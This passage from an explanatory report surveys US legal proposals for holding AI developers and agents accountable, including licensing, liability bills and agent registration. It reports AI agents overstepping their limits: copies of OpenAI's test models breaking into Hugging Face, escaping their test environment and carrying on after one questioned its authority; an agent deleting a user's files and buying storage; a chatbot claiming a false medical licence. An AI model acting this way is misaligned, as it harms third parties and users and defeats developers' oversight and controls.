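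Some state bills would license the company that runs the AI. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a board of autonomous medical practice, which could license companies to diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's involvement in each case. The company would have had to carry malpractice insurance equivalent to a human specialist's and meet the standard of a reasonable human provider in the same specialty.

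If the man with the ulcer had lived in Iowa under this law, the board could have investigated his renewal and reprimanded, fined or suspended the company. The company would have had to keep a copy of each version of its AI for two years after first using it, so that investigators could examine the version that made the decision. The bill also recognised a provider–patient relationship when a patient reasonably relied on the AI, which would have made it harder for the company to deny that it owed him a duty of care.

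But the bill would have made it harder for the board to restrict AI than to license it. Only one of the 11 members had to be a doctor. A rule that materially limited what AI providers could do would have needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so four members could block it. If the board took longer than 90 days over an application, or 120 in some cases, the company could get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the requirements. No other licensing board could have restricted the company's AI services.

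The bill followed model legislation written by the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Neither that bill nor a similar one in Idaho passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), but the institute published a new version of its model legislation in September.

### A chatbot with a false licence number

Pennsylvania has used its licensing law against a company that has no such permission. On 1 May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI and is a defendant in *Garcia* (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine*, 2026).

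A state investigator found a chatbot character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he felt sad and empty. According to the lawsuit, as Michigan Public (2026) recounts, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It said it was licensed to practise in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number.

Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI's developer relies on section 422.38 of the state's Medical Practice Act, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026). The state argues that using the title of psychiatrist to appear authorised to practise medicine is itself unauthorised practice. This is easier to prove than bad treatment because the state doesn't have to show that the chatbot harmed anyone.

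The company says every chat has a disclaimer that the characters are fictional. It could also argue that users create the characters, so the false title wasn't its own statement. A general disclaimer might not persuade a court if the chatbot then gives a patient a licence number.

Pennsylvania asked the Commonwealth Court for a preliminary injunction, an early order to stop the conduct. It is unclear whether the court has ruled. Even if the state wins, an order against using false titles might not affect a chatbot that gives the same advice without calling itself a doctor.

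### Did ChatGPT practise law?

A similar dispute has arisen in law, but the plaintiff is an insurer. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. It also accused OpenAI of abuse of process and of interfering with a contract.

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024. About a year later, she tried to reopen it with ChatGPT's help, and after the court refused, she used ChatGPT to start a new lawsuit. Nippon's complaint against OpenAI attributes 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements to ChatGPT's help, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon is seeking $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

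Both companies agree that ChatGPT isn't a lawyer. Nippon points out that it can pass a bar exam but that no American jurisdiction has admitted it to practise, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The court had not ruled by early June, and it is unclear whether it has since.

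Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and could have learned the law from a handbook, but a handbook could not have drafted a motion about her own settlement. Courts often distinguish general legal information from advice about one person's case, and a chatbot can provide both in a single conversation.

The court can penalise Dela Torre for baseless filings, as it could a lawyer, so the conduct rule still applies to someone. But she may be unable to pay $300,000, and penalising her wouldn't improve the advice ChatGPT gives to the next person. If OpenAI had to make ChatGPT refuse all requests for legal help, people who can't afford a lawyer would lose help with good claims as well as bad ones.

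### Forbid, waive or license?

States have three main ways to respond to an AI that does a professional's work: require a licensed human, waive the licence under supervision, or create a new licence. Texas takes the first approach to diagnosis. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), practitioners there may use AI if they meet conditions that include staying within the scope of their own licence and telling the patient.

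| | Require a licensed human | Waive the licence under supervision | License the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Texas's law on AI in diagnosis | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Iowa's failed bill |
| Who checks that the AI is competent? | The professional using it, and the FDA if it is a regulated device | The state's AI office, with doctors reviewing fewer cases over time | A new board |
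| What can the state do about one bad decision? | Discipline the professional | Demand changes or cancel the agreement | Reprimand, fine, restrict or suspend the company |
| Who owes the patient care? | The professional | The company, in the AI office's view | The company, under the statute |

The best argument for loosening the rules is that many people struggle to see a doctor. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The AI office also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also stop taking medicines for reasons such as cost or side effects. The Doctronic pilot also can't help people who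 never got a first prescription.

Utah already lets pharmacists give some emergency refills without a doctor's approval, so a refill without the AI wouldn't always involve a doctor's review. But the office concedes that a patient's recent history matters most for chronic conditions, which are the ones Doctronic handles.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told the Associated Press that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Those fears may explain some of the opposition, but doctors also have a reasonable argument about accountability. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for independent doctors in Iowa, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that a person with medical training should serve as a safety check.

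Doctors might rush that check. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients, which could leave doctors as short of time as the supermarket's recruiter.

Licensing the company avoids that problem by putting the duty on whoever can correct the AI. The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, as its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains. Bressman supports some form of licence but wants common national standards, because training in American medicine varied widely before reformers standardised it in the early twentieth century. He also thinks a written exam would be a poor test. A model could pass one and still invent facts, or agree too readily with a patient who insists that nothing has changed.

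## Which new rules would make someone answer for an AI agent's conduct?

Licensing AI would leave out most of what agents do, because nobody needs a licence for tasks like booking a gym class or ordering groceries. American lawmakers have proposed broader rules. Some of these would make developers pay for harm, while others would require agents to be registered or put safety duties on the largest AI companies. Some legal scholars would put duties on the AI itself.

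Congress had passed none of the federal bills described here by early December 2026. Any still pending when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Three proposals on liability

The *AI LEAD Act* would settle whether an AI agent is a product, a question one trial court decided in *Garcia* for only one app. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to congress.wiki. Under the bill, people harmed by an AI could sue its developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care.

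The bill counts financial loss as harm, which American product liability law mostly doesn't. The Texan in the earlier example, whose agent deleted her photos and designs and bought storage she didn't want, could claim the whole $6,100. To show that the design was careless, she would usually still have to point to a better one, such as one that used the recycle bin. But if nobody could reproduce the mistake, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer couldn't defend itself by saying it never designed the agent to delete photos. Its terms of service also couldn't unreasonably limit what it owed her.

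Anyone who uses an AI system, even at home, would be a deployer, which is a broader definition than the EU AI Act's. But a deployer would normally be liable only for substantially modifying the system or deliberately misusing it. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed, and would have to try to recover the money from the developer.

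The bill fits the Hugging Face break-in badly. Its test for defects applies at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI never released the main model involved. Those who may sue include individuals and attorneys general but not companies, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses. The bill would at least cover earlier harm, as long as the lawsuit was filed after it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act Section-by-Section Summary*.

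Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced with Senator Chris Murphy, would deal directly with break-ins by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

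This approach depends on what the company knew and did, so a court would not have to find intent in the software. It would also cover an unreleased prototype. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they could. A court would have to decide whether the closed test environment was a reasonable precaution, and the fact that the agent reached the internet in late May would be evidence that it wasn't. The bill would not cover the false murder tip because it involved no hacking.

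Hawley told a Senate hearing that agents are "a product", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But his bill is closer to a conduct rule for the agents' makers, since it wouldn't require a defect or a sale. It is unclear whether the bill has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced, but Hawley said only that the senators had announced it, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

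Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is the strictest on developers. She released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That could help people who had no contract with anybody involved, such as the volunteer whom an agent attacked online.

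| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The developer, and the deployer in limited cases | The developer and the operator | The developer |
| For what? | Harm from carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Hacking that the developer didn't reasonably guard against, or that the operator knew its agent would recklessly commit | Harm that an agent causes, even if the developer was careful |
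| What is the sanction? | Damages and court orders, plus civil penalties if the US Attorney General sues | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Civil liability |
| Status | In committee since 2025 | Announced 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft |

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, resembles the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm.

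### Who bears the harm that care can't prevent?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice between negligence and strict liability. Suppose a developer's agent will cause an average of $15 million of harm a year to people who aren't the developer's customers. The developer could make the agent check with a person before entering any account. This would cost $4 million a year and cut the expected harm to $5 million, so it's clearly worth doing: it prevents $10 million of harm.

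| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the precaution | Developer's yearly cost with it | Who bears the remaining $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $4 million | Victims, but the developer has no reason to take the precaution, so they bear all $15 million |
| Negligence | $15 million | $4 million | Victims |
| Strict liability | $15 million | $9 million | The developer |

Under either kind of liability, the developer saves money by taking the precaution. The agent is equally safe, and the total cost to society is $9 million in both cases. But under negligence, the people harmed in the remaining accidents get nothing, because the developer was careful.

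This assumes that a court knows what careful developers do. Suppose an extra test would cost a developer $1 million and cut the remaining harm from $5 million to $2 million, but nobody outside the company knows the test exists. Under negligence, the developer gains nothing by running it, because a court already considers the developer careful. Under strict liability, the test saves the developer $3 million in damages, so it has good reason to spend the $1 million.

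Victims also lack information. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues in a one-page brief that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. The group wants states to treat the most powerful AI like other exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Its model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. A person whose agent spent $5,000 without permission would still have to rely on other law.

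Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that Congress should adopt strict liability for AI developers more generally. That would be a larger change because it would apply to small losses, which are far more common.

### Innovation, insurance and open models

Critics of these bills argue that they would hold back American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues this about the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills. At the hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst worried about falling behind China. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors answer in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *AI LEAD Act*, that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive".

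The same numbers show when the critics are right. Suppose the developer earns $7 million a year from the agent before paying for the precaution or any damages. Under negligence, it spends $4 million on the precaution and makes $3 million in profit. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it would lose $2 million and would probably withdraw the agent. If the agent is worth only $7 million to everyone combined, withdrawing it is the right result, because the precaution and the remaining harm together cost society $9 million.

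But suppose customers also get $6 million of benefits beyond what they pay. The agent is then worth $13 million to society and should stay on the market. Unless the developer could raise its prices, it would still lose $2 million under strict liability. Strict liability is therefore most likely to remove useful agents when developers collect only a small part of the value they create. A negligence rule, by contrast, can keep agents on the market that do more harm than good.

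Even strict liability can fail to deter very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose the $15 million in expected harm comes from a 1% chance each year of a $1.5 billion disaster, and the precaution cuts that chance to 1 in 300. Without the precaution, a start-up worth $200 million has an expected loss of only $2 million. With it, the start-up spends $4 million and still expects to lose about $0.7 million, so it would save money by skipping a precaution that is well worth taking.

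Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full $1.5 billion would have to charge at least $15 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the start-up would save money by taking the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place and if someone is willing to insure such a large loss. The Future of Life Institute defends its model bill by arguing that such disasters would exceed what victims or deployers could insure, and insurers might refuse to cover developers for the same reason.

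Open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still. A developer that publishes one can't watch it or switch it off, and a stranger may remove the safeguards. Strict liability could make the developer pay for everything the stranger did. The AI LEAD Act would excuse the developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that the developer hadn't authorised or reasonably anticipated. Developers of open models usually expect others to modify them, so this exception may offer little protection.

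Companies disagree about whether open models make the world safer. 葉 reports that more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about terrorism and biological weapons.

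If an American shop built its agent on a foreign open model, the AI LEAD Act could make the shop pay in the developer's place. To prevent this, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits. But a developer with no American assets might ignore both the requirement and any court judgment. The shop would then have a strong reason to choose a model whose maker could pay, which would favour big American companies.

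### How much should users answer for?

Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says it remains unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell models to do (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Pearson (2026) would protect end users from negligence claims altogether, because AI models are so complex and unpredictable that users can't easily judge the risks.

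This is a good argument for someone whose agent commits a break-in when asked for a gym class. It is weaker for someone who gives an agent a credit card and access to their employer's payment system, then ignores it for a week. Users don't need to understand a model to know that it shouldn't have unlimited money. The AI LEAD Act mostly protects careless users too, since it makes users liable for deliberate misuse but not for inattention. Existing state law might still apply to careless users.

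A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, according to PYMNTS. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its main design specifications. Immunity makes some sense if a lawyer reads a draft before filing it and can catch mistakes, but much less if an agent files the document by itself.

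### The case for using existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, back the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules, according to Eastland. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called them "morally binding", which presumably means that no court can enforce them.

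Existing law is available now, and courts can adapt it to situations no legislator imagined. Ohm praised this flexibility at the hearing, even though he also wants strict liability. He suggested that injured people could sue under ordinary tort law and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could treat agents' attacks as unfair or deceptive business practices.

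Criminal law is less adaptable. Ohm said the accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present hacking law. Bailey also doubts that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

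Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, is more hopeful about existing law. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it didn't know an agent might behave this way. He thinks that after the second, third and fourth accidents, a company's conduct is at least "knowing". This is a persuasive argument for negligence. But a prosecutor would have to prove something closer to knowledge that this particular agent was inside Hugging Face's systems, and knowing that agents sometimes escape doesn't establish that.

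Existing law also develops slowly because companies settle. *Garcia* and Oscar Nilsson's lawsuit over the self-driving car both settled before any higher court ruled on them. Bessent wants the creators of AI to be liable for what they build, but someone harmed by a careful developer currently has no claim in most cases. Taken literally, his argument would support Trahan's bill better than it supports existing law.

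### Registering agents and making them loyal

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would regulate agents before they do harm. Warner published a draft in June 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill was introduced in the Senate on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The details here come from the June draft.

The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office says the act would give people a right to have an agent use large online platforms for them, such as to shop, bank or book travel. Platforms would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon could then no longer keep out a rival's shopping agent merely by telling it to leave. Amazon could still refuse an agent for security reasons, but it would have to publish those reasons in a report to the FTC,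 and the agent's provider could fix the problem or appeal.

Only agents registered with the FTC would get this access. The FTC would have 180 days to evaluate each one and could authorise independent bodies to certify them. These checks would cover privacy and security across many different tasks.

A registered agent would have several duties to its user:

- It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
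- It would have to act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
- It would have to record its actions in real time and give the user the records.
- It could not pass its authority to anyone else without the user's express and specific consent, which the user could withdraw.

Users could not waive these duties. The provider would have to take reasonable steps to make its agents comply, and the FTC could deregister providers that repeatedly broke the rules. It could also treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 users would count as 10,000 violations.

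The Davos sponsorship would be a good case for these rules, because the agent committed Sebastian Heyneman to a payment he hadn't asked for or expected. The limit on delegation would help with agents that split a task among thousands of others, since the user would first have to agree, but many users might agree by clicking a box without reading it.

The bill offers less to people other than the agent's user. The agent in the Australian gym case was arguably loyal, since it got its user into the class. The customer it removed would have no claim under these duties, because the agent would owe them only to its user. A strong duty of loyalty could even make such behaviour more likely if developers didn't balance it with rules about how agents treat other people.

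*AI AGENT Act*, a shorter summary from Senator Warner's office, lists protecting businesses from the misuse of agents among the bill's aims. But the draft leaves most of this to the FTC, which would have to set up a working group and develop proposals on harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". The draft doesn't settle whether the Swiss businessman could hold Heyneman to the deal. Because registration is a condition of access to large platforms, the bill might do little about an unregistered agent on a small gym's website.

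Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bill on agent security. It would set new security standards for companies, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). Such standards could make break-ins rarer, but somebody would still have to decide who is responsible when an agent that meets them breaks in anyway.

### Duties on the largest developers

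California and New York have passed laws that put duties on AI companies themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Unlike most of the EU AI Act's duties, these laws don't depend on a product's intended purpose, so a company can't avoid them by saying its model is for meeting notes rather than hiring. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover models the company uses only internally, so unreleased prototypes aren't automatically exempt the way they are under many product rules.

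SB 53 also removes the need to decide what an AI intended. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But the definition covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That excludes a stolen place in a gym class, and probably the Hugging Face break-in.

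Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. In California, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. Prosecutors and OpenAI could argue over whether the July attack met that description.

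The fines are modest. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that wants to keep its reputation may care more about having to publish a plan than about the fine for breaking it.

A federal bill could replace both laws. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). In return, large developers nationwide would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Developers that didn't comply could face civil penalties and court orders.

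The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Representative Lieu's office says companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model and its records for investigators. Preserving those records would help the other proposals work, because victims could use them to prove that a company was careless.

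All these duties concern how a company prepares for danger. If a company followed its plan and its agent still sent a false tip to the police, the regulator would have no violation to act on.

### Could an AI have legal duties of its own?

The most direct way to fill the gap would be to give AI agents their own duty to obey the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues for this, partly because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent. If AI agents had legal duties, courts could hold the companies behind them vicariously liable for breaches.

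Courts could instead treat an agent's actions as if a human had taken them, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for traffic infractions. The institute calls this the "Fictive Approach" and worries that it would lead courts to overlook important differences between humans and AI. Duties written for AI could account for those differences, for instance by limiting how fast an agent spends money.

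A legal duty placed on an AI agent could have an effect even though the agent can't be punished, because others could be held liable when the agent breaches it. Suppose a law said that an agent must not enter a computer system without permission. If an agent broke into a gym's booking system, the court would find that the agent had breached its duty and make the company responsible for the agent pay. The gym wouldn't have to prove a design defect or carelessness by anyone at the company.

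The duty would also give developers a standard to train and test agents against. A registration scheme like Warner's could deny registration to agents that often breached the duty. His draft is already worded to place the duty of care on the agent, and it requires the provider to make the agent comply.

Opponents see no need to place legal duties on the agent itself. In a brief on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that AI is not a legal person, that responsibility rests with the companies behind it, and that it should never be a defence that the AI acted on its own. Giving an agent duties needn't conflict with this, because the law could do so without giving it rights or letting it own anything. But a legislature might create the duty without saying who pays when the agent breaches it. Companies could then blame the agent, as some participants did in Nguyen and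 colleagues' experiment, and the victim would be no better off.

Deciding which laws an agent should obey is also difficult. Many offences depend on intent, so a rule to "obey the criminal law" gives an agent less guidance than it seems to. Laws also differ between places and are often unclear. For example, a tenant might ask an agent to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating, which is lawful in some American states under certain conditions and risky in others. The tenant could be evicted if the agent takes chances, but an agent that refuses whenever it is unsure would be useless to them.

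An agent might also understand its duty and ignore it. The attack on Hugging Face continued even after one of OpenAI's agents questioned whether it was authorised. A legal duty would change behaviour only if developers trained agents to prioritise it over finishing the task.

### Which agent did it?

A duty on agents requires some way to tell one agent from another, which is difficult. Davis Wright Tremaine reports METR's findings that more than 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face attack and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack. They were parallel copies of the models OpenAI was testing. A prosecutor could describe this as 700 break-ins, one break-in by a group, or one act by OpenAI. The other 500 or so agents might be accomplices or might have been discussing something else.

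The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and co-authors separate two problems. The first is connecting each act to a human or company, so that a victim knows whom to sue. The second is identifying the agent as a lasting unit with goals of its own, which matters if the law is meant to influence the agent's behaviour as well as its owner's. The second problem is much harder when agents can be copied. A court order for one of the 700 agents to stop would have little effect if OpenAI, or the agent itself, could start an identical copy under another name.

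Arbel and co-authors propose a special kind of company for AI, which could own property, make contracts and be sued. Courts could then enforce legal duties against the company's assets. If the Davos agent had worked through such a company, the Swiss businessman could have checked whether it had 24,000 francs before making the deal, and could have sued it afterwards.

Ordinary companies share this weakness. A developer could put each agent in a separate company with $100 in the bank, and victims could collect no more than $100. Legislators could require a minimum amount of money or insurance, but they would need to know how much harm one agent might do. They would also need a way to stop people from running agents outside the scheme.

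Penalties may be simpler if they don't depend on the number of agents. Warner's draft bases fines on the number of users affected. A similar rule for outsiders could count the people or organisations that an agent harmed. Hugging Face would then count as one harmed organisation, whether one agent broke in or 700 did.
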